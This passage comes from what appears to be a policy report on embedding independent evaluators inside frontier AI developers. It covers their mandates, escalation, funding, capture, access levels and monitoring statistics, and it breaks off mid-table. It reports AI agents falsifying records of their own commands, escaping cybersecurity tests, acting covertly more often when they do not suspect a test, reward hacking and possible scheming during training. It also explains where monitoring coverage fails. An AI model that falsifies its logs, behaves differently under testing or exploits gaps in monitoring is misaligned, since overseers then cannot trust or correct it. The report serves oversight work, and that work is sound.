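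An open search that finds nothing means little unless readers know how hard the monitor looked, so an exploratory mandate should require the monitor to report its methods, its hours and the places it did not search. Charnock and colleagues start with defined areas and hope that broader investigations will later turn up "unknown unknowns". A sensible compromise would be to list the claims to verify and reserve a fixed share of the monitor's time, perhaps a quarter, for questions the monitor picks itself. Otherwise, checking the listed claims will tend to take up the whole contract.

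### Systems, unexpected findings and timing

If a mandate does not say which systems it covers, the developer can exclude an embarrassing one later. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of three areas for internal use: agent monitoring, the security controls and permissions that restrict agents, and model alignment. For the first two, it would be better to define systems by what they can do than by name. A definition such as "every agent that can write to the training cluster" still applies after the company renames its tools or moves a project to another team.

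Kalkar and colleagues recommend fixing an "evaluation boundary", a record of the version, components, tools, uses and exclusions to which a finding applies. Each new version of the model must then be assessed again. This is sound practice for a product that a hospital or a bank buys. But models and tools inside a frontier developer change all the time, so a boundary tied to one version could be obsolete before the monitor finishes its report. A mandate can avoid this by defining the systems it covers by function, provided the monitor dates its evidence.

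Monitors also need a right to investigate unexpected findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant every request for additional relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they must share with the evaluator. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research asked for a fuller set of transcripts to make up for limitations in what they had first received, and OpenAI agreed to extra visits, though it did not have to. A monitor on a fixed schedule may not even ask, because a new line of inquiry could make it miss the deadline for the planned work. The clause granting this right should therefore allow spare time and set a date by which the company must answer. Otherwise the company could in effect refuse a request by replying slowly, without giving a reason.

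Developers reasonably worry that "following the evidence" could become an excuse to browse trade secrets. Logging what the monitor opens and comparing the log with the agreed scope addresses much of this concern.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with closer investigations prompted by serious incidents and major changes. They argue for this largely by pointing to faults in the alternatives. A developer that can choose when to commission reviews may choose times when it expects good results. Fixed dates give staff time to tidy up beforehand. Reviews triggered by events depend on the developer to report events that only it can see. Unannounced checks, which are normal in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards, avoid these problems but are hard to arrange when each visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. An embedded team already has clearance and laptops, so surprise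 checks might be most practical as a supplement to continuous presence.

METR has so far worked at intervals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supported periodic third-party assessment of risks from internal use, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. Choosing between continuous and periodic monitoring is partly a choice between depth and breadth. The same staff could monitor one company continuously or assess four companies once or twice a year, but monitoring only one would provide no information about its competitors.

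### Reporting, and where the recommendations differ

The reporting clause settles who reads the findings, when they read them, and who decides the final wording. If it sets no deadline for the developer's comments, the developer can hold a draft until the findings are too old to matter. The monitor is in effect a consultant if the clause names no reader outside the developer.

Evaluators have made their own demands. On 18 September, six days after the pledges by Amodei and Altman, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for independent evaluators with full editorial control, and for several organisations with different expertise in each company. It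 also calls for evaluators to be free to disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and to be protected from retaliation by companies. They should have the same access as highly privileged employees, it says, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Charnock and colleagues endorse the Forum's conditions on independence and give more detail on procedure. They want a detailed public report at least every quarter, listing any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer should then publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for those it declines.

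METR gives priority to informing the public. Its home page lists a proposal for keeping people outside the companies better informed about the danger of losing control of advanced AI, and its practice suggests what it wants. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote its own questionnaire for the four companies, interviewed staff and could publish without the companies' approval. In July it also set out which questions an outside investigation of misbehaving agents should answer, what access this might require and how investigators should share the results. However, Charnock and colleagues note that the published risk report does not mark every place where supporting context is missing.

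The proposals differ mostly on who should hear from the monitor and when. The Forum wants evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered" communication with the board, apparently at any time. Charnock and colleagues send a concern to the board only if it is serious or the company has left it unresolved. They would eventually add a government body, which the Forum's letter does not mention. The Forum makes several evaluators per company a minimum condition and wants them to publish their disagreements. Charnock and colleagues would bring in more organisations where necessary, as the work expands.

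They also differ on redaction. Both would let the developer redact only narrow categories of sensitive information, but the Forum adds that the process must be time-limited, while Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluator should say whether any deletion affects its conclusions. A mandate could adopt both requirements. The burden of proof is a separate problem. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had just run a long assessment of loss-of-control risk across several companies, complains that evaluators must now justify in advance any information they want to share. A better clause would let the monitor publish by default and make the company justify each deletion.

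Staff interviews may be the hardest point to agree on. The Forum asks for candid conversations, but these are of limited use if the monitor cannot report what it learned. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research may publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI if an employee is mistaken, but it can also keep a true and important remark from readers. If OpenAI declines to attest to the remark and Apollo cannot establish it independently, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined.

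### The escalation ladder

A developer may not act on a monitor's report, even a good one. In March METR told Anthropic about a bug that left the calls of subagents (agents that other agents start) unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public account describes no procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had declined to fix it. Charnock and colleagues propose a series of escalating steps for such cases.

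It starts with a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must review the findings and oversee the response. This keeps a concern from staying with the team whose work the monitor has criticised. But the officer still works for the company, so may have reason to play down a finding that would delay a release. The officer may also lack the authority to delay it.

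The board or a similar body sits above the officer. Charnock and colleagues mention OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board can overrule management, but only if it is independent enough to want to, and it needs members who can follow a technical dispute. OpenAI's committee has at least one such member. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models from human feedback, sits on it, according to the introduction to the lectures in Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano also leads the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of. That may help METR get a hearing, though a critic could reasonably ask how independent the two are of each other.

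Charnock and colleagues do not examine which criteria should trigger escalation, and these may be the hardest part to write in practice. If the monitor must first declare a concern "serious", it has to confront management each time. A deadline would be simpler. The mandate could require that any important recommendation go to the board automatically if management has not accepted it, or rejected it with reasons, within thirty days. This works best with continuous monitoring, since a monitor that visits only periodically may not learn until its next visit that nothing has changed.

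The last escalation step is to a government body, for cases such as a likely violation of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The monitor would send it a largely unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues think this step may be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary, because a developer that fears direct reporting to government may refuse to host any monitor. The chosen body may also be unable to do much. CAISI, for example, needs developers' consent to run its own tests. Those drafting a mandate should name the body in advance and check that it has some power to act on what it receives.

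Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to keep their whistleblowing rights, with protection against retaliation by the developer and by their own employer. An evaluation organisation that hopes to keep its access could be as unhappy about a leak as the developer is.

### Legal protection and staffing

Without legal protection, evaluators who attack a company's systems could be sued, even if the company invited them. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a 2024 workshop of Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers called for "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. In a mandate, a safe harbour is the developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without one, a cautious evaluator may drop its most aggressive tests or soften the wording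 of its findings.

A developer's promise not to sue binds only that developer. If a red-teaming exercise reached another firm's servers, that firm could still sue, so a mandate for red-teaming also needs to say who would pay. A contract also can't stop a court from ordering the monitor to hand over its files. A federal court once ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach, and lawyers in the current cases against OpenAI might well want to see what outside investigators wrote. The parties can agree that the monitor will warn the developer of such a demand and ask the court for confidential treatment, where the law allows.

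Staffing is a more ordinary constraint and may be a tighter one. Anthropic gave employee-level access to six METR researchers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell expects a team that size to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the reading. Finding more people may be hard, since METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers.

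A mandate can limit the question to what the available evaluators can answer, though it cannot supply more evaluators. Six people could probably answer the 99% question above, but they could not honestly say whether Anthropic is safe. The mandate should also specify how much computing power the monitor may use and name more than one contact inside the company, since OpenAI fired the person who was its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

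### Who chooses and pays the monitor

A developer that can choose among several evaluators can choose a lenient one, and the evaluators know it. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another. NPR found the same imbalance of power between AI developers and their evaluators, with no uniform rules to correct it.

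A monitor's other business with the developer makes the pressure worse. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a large consulting firm, is the clearest test so far. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Accenture was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

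This is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture may stand to lose more than its evaluation fee if it falls out with Anthropic. Putting Faculty in charge does not remove the problem, because Accenture owns Faculty and profits from the other business with Anthropic. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. American law has since barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

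Anthropic's choice has some merit. A firm of Accenture's size can supply staff that nonprofits cannot, and Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled. There is also no public evidence that Faculty has softened a finding. Accenture did not receive the deepest access either. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported in mid-October that METR was the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels. The arrangement could be acceptable for narrow technical work that others can repeat, but it is poorly suited to judging whether Anthropic manages its risks well. A mandate that allowed it should at least require Accenture to publish how much it earns from Anthropic.

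A monitor with nonprofit funding doesn't have to charge developers a fee, but it still depends on them for access. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need a developer's money to survive. However, AI companies give it model access and free usage, and it needs their permission to do its main work. Conflict-of-interest rules handle this kind of dependence worst. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, cannot stop the hope of future access from shaping a current evaluation. It also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

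The host company's competitors can also have a financial interest in the monitor. Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. A mandate that requires disclosure only of ties to the host company would miss Anthropic's investment.

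### Pooled funding

The most direct remedy is for developers to pay their monitors through a fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each contribute a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large listed companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

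Kalkar and colleagues want a similar fund, backed by a statute that would make the companies pay in advance. The companies and evaluators would have no role in governing it. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for retesting, replication and incident response, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The reserve would be valuable because it would let a second team check a suspiciously clean report without asking the company for money.

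The argument for compulsory funding is that voluntary funding lasts only as long as donors are willing to give. Kalkar and colleagues discuss Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' content. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, and the trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts. This protects individual members well, but the board still relies on Meta to replenish the trust.

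Who selects a monitor is a separate question from who pays it, and selection may matter more. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. The firm's payment is less of a problem there because the firm cannot choose a sympathetic reviewer. If a fund paid the evaluators but developers chose them, the developers could still pick sympathetic ones.

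Even a well-designed fund cannot guarantee monitors access, because the developer would still control laptops, passwords and introductions. The developer would also have legitimate security concerns about strangers near its models. Nuclear safeguards offer a partial precedent, since states must consent to the individual inspectors who visit them, partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI fund could let a developer reject individuals for stated security reasons, but limit the number of refusals so that the developer could not keep rejecting people until it got the team it wanted.

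### Rotation, cooling-off and capture

Monitors can also lose their independence without any money changing hands. "Capture" happens when a monitor gradually moves towards the interests of those it watches, and people who share an office, a cafeteria and a set of technical problems with a company's staff seem especially prone to it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that AI evaluators begin some way towards capture because they and developers already share staff, funders and friends. METR's founder, for example, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

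Cooling-off periods are meant to keep the hope of a future job from influencing a monitor's judgment. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior auditors face a similar wait before taking top financial posts at a client. AEF-1's employment check covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still answer "No" on this check. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

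Charnock and colleagues discuss cooling-off periods and rotation but leave both out of their core recommendations and rely mainly on disclosure. They argue that few people have the expertise and that strict rules would make hiring even harder. Disclosure is a weak substitute when the conflict is a pending job offer. A mandate could at least require evaluators to leave the project once job talks with the developer begin, which would leave the monitor short one person for a few months.

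Banking and nuclear power have the longest experience with resident inspectors. Most of the evidence on capture in these industries comes from individual cases, which show how capture happens better than how often. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. His report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job, the full length of METR's assessment at Anthropic in March. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed placed at Goldman Sachs and fired in 2012, later released recordings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to press the bank. The New York Fed denied that it fired her because of her findings, and a judge dismissed her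 lawsuit.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant and limits their stay to seven years. That would be far too long at an AI developer, where even one year would span several generations of models. But frequent rotation loses the knowledge of internal systems that makes an embedded monitor useful. Where rotation is impractical, Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff from the same evaluation organisation who do not work at the developer should review the findings.

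A nuclear case suggests that this may not be enough. In 2001 the Commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run for some weeks past the date by which its staff had wanted a safety inspection. When the plant shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the delay had been allowed largely to spare the owner expense. The officials who agreed to it worked at headquarters, not at the plant. An evaluator's head office, which negotiates the next agreement with the developer, could be similarly reluctant to impose expense on it, so at least one reviewer should come from an organisation that is not seeking further work with the developer.

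## How does access limit what a monitor can conclude?

Even a monitor with no ties to the developer can answer only the questions its access allows. Suppose one monitor has read a company's policy on agent monitoring, and another has run a misbehaving agent through the live system to see whether an alarm went off. Both might write that "monitoring appears adequate", and an outside reader couldn't tell from that sentence which of them had tested the system.

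The table lists seven kinds of access, with one claim that each can test and one that it cannot.

| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | The model can write a working exploit for a known software flaw | The model has no hidden trigger that changes its behaviour |
| Reasoning text | The model seldom mentions that it may be in a test | The model seldom suspects that it is in a test |
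| Internals | The model registers tests more often than it mentions them | The company has not connected the model to its training servers |
| Training checkpoints | The model began to reason about its graders midway through training | Real training tasks rewarded the model for doing so |
| Records of internal use | Staff reviewed every recorded high-severity alert within 24 hours | Agents did nothing harmful in sessions that left no record |
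| Documents | The evidence in a risk report supports the report's conclusion | That evidence is accurate and complete |
| Private talks with staff | Engineers know and use the procedure for reporting a misbehaving agent | The procedure would catch an agent that hid its actions |

### Testing the model

A monitor has "black-box" access if it can only send prompts to a model and cannot look inside it. Such a monitor can prove that the model has an ability by getting the model to show it once. Proving that the model lacks an ability is much harder, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that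 change its behaviour). A developer can help by supplying a version of the model without safety training, so that refusals don't hide its abilities.

Questions about a model's aims are harder still to answer, even for the developer. In their later paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe a reward-seeking Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

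A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only send prompts would have measured the 13.2% rate, little more than half the rate o3 showed with those passages removed.

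Reasoning text helps with this problem and with ordinary misbehaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which monitors caught 52% of misbehaviour on average without an agent's reasoning and 80% with it. But a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its behaviour. Apollo Research points to Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, where probes of the model's internal state found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put such awareness into words only 0.8% of the time. Training can also make reasoning text less reliable. Anthropic has reported that, because of a technical error, rewards depended partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which gives a model some incentive to write reasoning that looks good.

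Access to internals lets a monitor study activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour became more common. This is a direct way to test how a model would act if it believed the situation was real. The results still need interpretation, because a probe that seems to detect awareness of a test might be responding to something else, such as an oddly worded prompt.

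Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need, at a minimum, raw reasoning text, activations, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). It also proposes that companies give outside evaluators the equivalent of any access their own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

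Apollo specialises in this kind of testing and would gain from better access, but the o3 result still supports its main point. The parity rule is the most useful part of the proposal, because a company can hardly call a tool unworkable when its own staff have just used it. However, the rule would not help outsiders with a question that the company had never tried to test.

A monitor with access to training checkpoints can catch a tendency that the finished model no longer shows. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post by a researcher at Apollo, argues that a scheming model escapes detection at the end of training only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning has become unreadable. Early in training, it would probably misjudge when to misbehave or still have readable reasoning. The post gives a personal estimate of somewhat over 50% that scheming, if it arises, will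 be easier to detect during training.

Tests on checkpoints can show that a model games the evaluator's tests, but not that it gamed the real training tasks and earned reward for it. To check that, the monitor has to see the training data. Even all of the data would leave out the developer's decisions during training. For example, a team that notices ugly reasoning may add examples of nicer reasoning and continue training. Each such repair can be sensible, but after enough of them the team has in effect trained the model to hide its reasoning. The post therefore recommends that developers log what they saw during training and what they changed in response.

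### Testing the company

None of this would tell a monitor what employees do with the model. For that it needs records, documents and conversations.

A monitor can use records to settle factual questions about the activity they cover, but records are often incomplete. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, as Charnock and colleagues note. Agents had also falsified the record of their own commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Summary figures can mislead even when they are correct, because a very small share of traffic can carry a large share of the risk. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but its monitors for reasoning text did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which the agents escaped.

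Documents let a monitor test a developer's argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR had the report and some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support this claim. The finding did not require working on site or using a company laptop, but it left open whether the risk was in fact low. To settle that, METR would have needed evidence that the report did not contain.

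Staff can explain which evidence is missing, and why. One Anthropic employee told METR that strengthening training environments was the main defence against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring to earn reward without doing the task. This is good evidence of what the company relies on, but much weaker evidence that the defence works. A monitor with several kinds of access could test the defence by picking some environments at random and trying to exploit them.

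METR's own requests combine all these kinds of access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, under METR's July proposal for investigating misbehaving agents, outsiders would have to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the original environments, and interviews with staff. Running the model matters because repeated trials can show whether behaviour seen once in a transcript was a fluke or a stable tendency. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face inquiry that followed, the investigators could not query the model.

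On 14 October METR added conditions for risk assessments more generally. CNA reported that METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Privacy matters because an employee whose manager is in the room will probably describe the official procedure, which the monitor could have read for itself.

### Access levels and assurance levels

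Two scales published in January 2026 were designed to make differences in access easier to communicate. One, by Charnock and colleagues, describes levels of access that a developer can give to people who test a model for dangerous capabilities. It is meant to help specify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for without defining.

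| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, raw reasoning text, checkpoints, versions without safety training | Minimal, such as the standing instructions given to the model and brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning and the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Substantial, such as a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
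| AL3 | White-box: adds full access to activations and to the signals used in training | Comprehensive, such as complete internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Although AL1 is the lowest level and is called "minimal," the outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not have met it, because evaluators had about a week with the models. Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 clearly within developers' reach. AL3 was more experimental because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box testing on a closed frontier model.

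One kind of access often cannot make up for a lack of another. A backdoor may be very hard to find with queries alone, even for someone who has the full training data. Extra documents are of little use to a team with no time to read them. A lack of time can also prevent a monitor from reaching any conclusion. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Giving no assessment was more honest than giving a weak one, though it was no help to readers looking only for a pass or a fail.

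Brundage and colleagues define AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-3 and above, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues advise frontier developers in general to begin at AAL-1, and the leading ones to aim for AAL-2 soon. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

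An access level therefore describes what access the testers had, while an assurance level describes how far a reader can rely on their conclusions. A team with AL3 access to one model could measure that model's abilities very accurately and still not know whether employees were running a stronger model with agent monitoring switched off. An auditor might learn a good deal about how a company makes safety decisions without seeing any model activations. An access level is also easier to check, because it depends mostly on whether the developer supplied specific items. An assurance level depends on the auditor's judgment of its own work, which auditors have some reason to rate generously.

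Neither scale was designed for embedded evaluators. AL3 includes the company's rules on which employees may use which systems, but not talking to the employees. A report could usefully give an access level for each model tested and an assurance level for each conclusion, which would stop a strong result on one question from making the other conclusions seem better supported than they are.

Deeper access seems to allow stronger statements. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the four companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the depth of access and breadth of analysis let METR bound risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. This is METR's assessment of its own work, but readers can check it by comparing the caveats in the reports.

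### What a clean search is worth

Access also determines how much a reader should infer when a monitor finds nothing. Suppose a company holds a large set of agent records, 20 of which show a serious problem. The monitor reads a random 5% of the records and recognises half of the problem records it reads.

Each problem record has a 5% chance of being in the sample and then a 50% chance of recognition, so the monitor detects it with probability 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. It misses that record with probability 97.5%, and misses all 20 with probability 0.975^20, or about 60%. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

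1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^20 ≈ 0.40

So even an honest and competent monitor in this position would report more often than not that it had found nothing. Doubling the sample to 10% would raise the chance of detection to about 64%. Keeping the sample at 5% but using a reader who recognised every case would have the same effect, and might cost less.

A clean result from such a search is weak evidence that the records contain no serious problems. Someone who initially thought the records were equally likely to contain 20 serious problems or none should still put the chance of 20 at about 38% after the monitor reports finding none.

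The formula also assumes that the monitor finds or misses each record independently, which can make 40% too optimistic. If all 20 records came from one long agent session and the monitor sampled whole sessions, the chance of finding anything would be about 5%, because the monitor would miss every problem unless it drew that session. Recognition may not be independent across records either. If "half" means an even chance that the reader understands this kind of misbehaviour at all, the chance of detection is about 32%, because a reader who doesn't understand it will miss every example.

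If all 20 records lie in a system outside the mandate, the monitor has no chance of finding any of them, however many records it reads elsewhere. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an error of this kind in a search that Anthropic itself ran this summer. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic noticed them only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, which a more careful reading of the original 141,000 would not have revealed.

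Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding known cases again is a sensible check, but four are too few to prove much. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The known incidents may also be easier to spot than any that remain, because an AI search originally found three of them. A monitor can better estimate what share of incidents its readers catch by planting a few dozen realistic cases among the records and counting how many they find.

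When the developer picks the sample, the formula fails for a different reason. The 5% still describes how much the monitor read, but it is no longer the chance that a problem record was included. A company could reduce that chance to zero by deliberately withholding the problem records, or distort the sample unintentionally by sending the records that are complete and easy to export. In the Hugging Face case, activity was missing because the agents' computing environments had reset or shut down early, and a monitor may well want to read sessions that end abruptly.

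A report that says "we found nothing" should therefore say what the monitor searched, who chose it and what the company refused to provide. For the invented search, it might read:

> We read a random 5% of the sessions listed in the training cluster's access log for February and found no serious misbehaviour. We drew the sample ourselves. In a trial with planted cases, our readers recognised about half. At that rate, if the listed sessions had included 20 serious cases, we would have had about a 40% chance of finding at least one. The company refused our request for the security team's test records.

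The refusal should appear next to the finding because it shows where the 40% figure stops applying. METR already publishes part of this information. In their review of Anthropic's misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues begin by stating the review's narrow basis and add that they lacked the access Anthropic later announced. Such a statement lets readers judge how far to trust a review before they reach its conclusions.

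A finding also needs a date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically if one stops being true. In the invented case, the finding would lapse if the company moved its agents to a cluster that the access log did not cover.

### The security case against broad access

Developers have good reasons not to solve these problems by giving monitors access to everything. Every additional person or computer with access to a model gives an attacker another way in. Charnock and colleagues note that stolen credentials are among the most common ways attackers first enter an organisation, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. With deep enough access, an intruder could copy a model's weights, remove its safeguards or insert a backdoor. An evaluator may be an easier target than the developer. METR reported that after attackers stole its key for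 public models, it also found that someone had systematically probed its public-facing infrastructure.

Evaluators could do damage, by accident or on purpose. Even with only grey-box access, a skilled tester can learn trade secrets by working out facts about a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. A dishonest tester could use a model that has no safeguards to prepare a cyberattack. Someone who works with several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

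The usual safeguards come from industries that already let outsiders see secrets. A company can restrict a monitor to devices that the company owns and controls. Reuters reported that in this summer's test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, the two evaluators were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Supervised rooms give similar protection for the most sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues describe American patent cases in which reviewers read source code on the owner's secured computers, take no copies and have every inspection logged. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room and can read a bank's systems but not change them.

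Logging shows whether a monitor has kept to its mandate and lets the developer cut off an account that shows unusual activity. Least-privilege permissions limit the potential damage by giving each evaluator access only to what a particular task requires. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts that expire when the work ends.

These measures protect some secrets much better than others. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* distinguishes diffuse information, such as training data, which is valuable mainly in bulk, from concentrated information, such as an algorithmic trick that fits in a sentence. A locked-down laptop can stop an evaluator from removing a million transcripts, but not from remembering the trick. To protect concentrated information, developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements and on waiting periods before an evaluator may join a competitor. They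 accept the same risk from their own employees, some of whom can join a rival without a waiting period. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an embedded evaluator could in some respects be safer than an employee.

Security measures can also weaken a monitor's findings. An escort is reasonable when the monitor is working at a server, but defeats the purpose of a private interview. A detailed log protects the developer, but a manager who sees it could work out which problem the monitor is pursuing and tidy up before the next request. One remedy would be to show the log to the company's security staff but not to the teams under review. Strict least-privilege permissions suit a monitor that is checking a known claim, but work poorly for one looking for unexpected problems, because it can't say in advance which files it will need.

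Some proposals avoid showing the monitor raw material. An evaluator could write instructions for an AI grader, have the developer run it over the training data and receive only the scores. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This could be a good way to begin where the alternative is no access. But the monitor then has to trust that the developer ran the right program on the right data, and higher assurance levels are supposed to reduce that kind of reliance. The training-run post suggests two options that seem better for early work. The developer could share a narrow slice of data from between two checkpoints that behave differently, or all the data from an old training run whose secrets have lost much of their value. In both cases the monitor would see real evidence, though it would not learn much about the current model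 from an old run.

When a developer withholds something, the monitor can name the conclusions that this rules out. CNA reported that Anthropic does not give METR access to model architecture (the basic design of the network), customer data or legally privileged information. Protecting architecture is understandable, since a competitor could learn a lot from a short description. But architecture can also affect safety, because some designs may give a model more control over what appears in its written reasoning. METR can still measure whether a finished Claude model's reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour, but it would find it much harder to say whether a design Anthropic is planning will make the next model's reasoning less reliable.

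## What have outside evaluators found inside AI companies, and what could they not check?

METR published five assessments in 2026 that drew on deep access to frontier developers, and Redwood Research contributed to two of them. Four each covered a single company. The fifth, the Frontier Risk Report, covered four companies and relied mainly on models and information that those companies shared with METR.

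| Subject and publication date | Evaluators | Time | Main limit |
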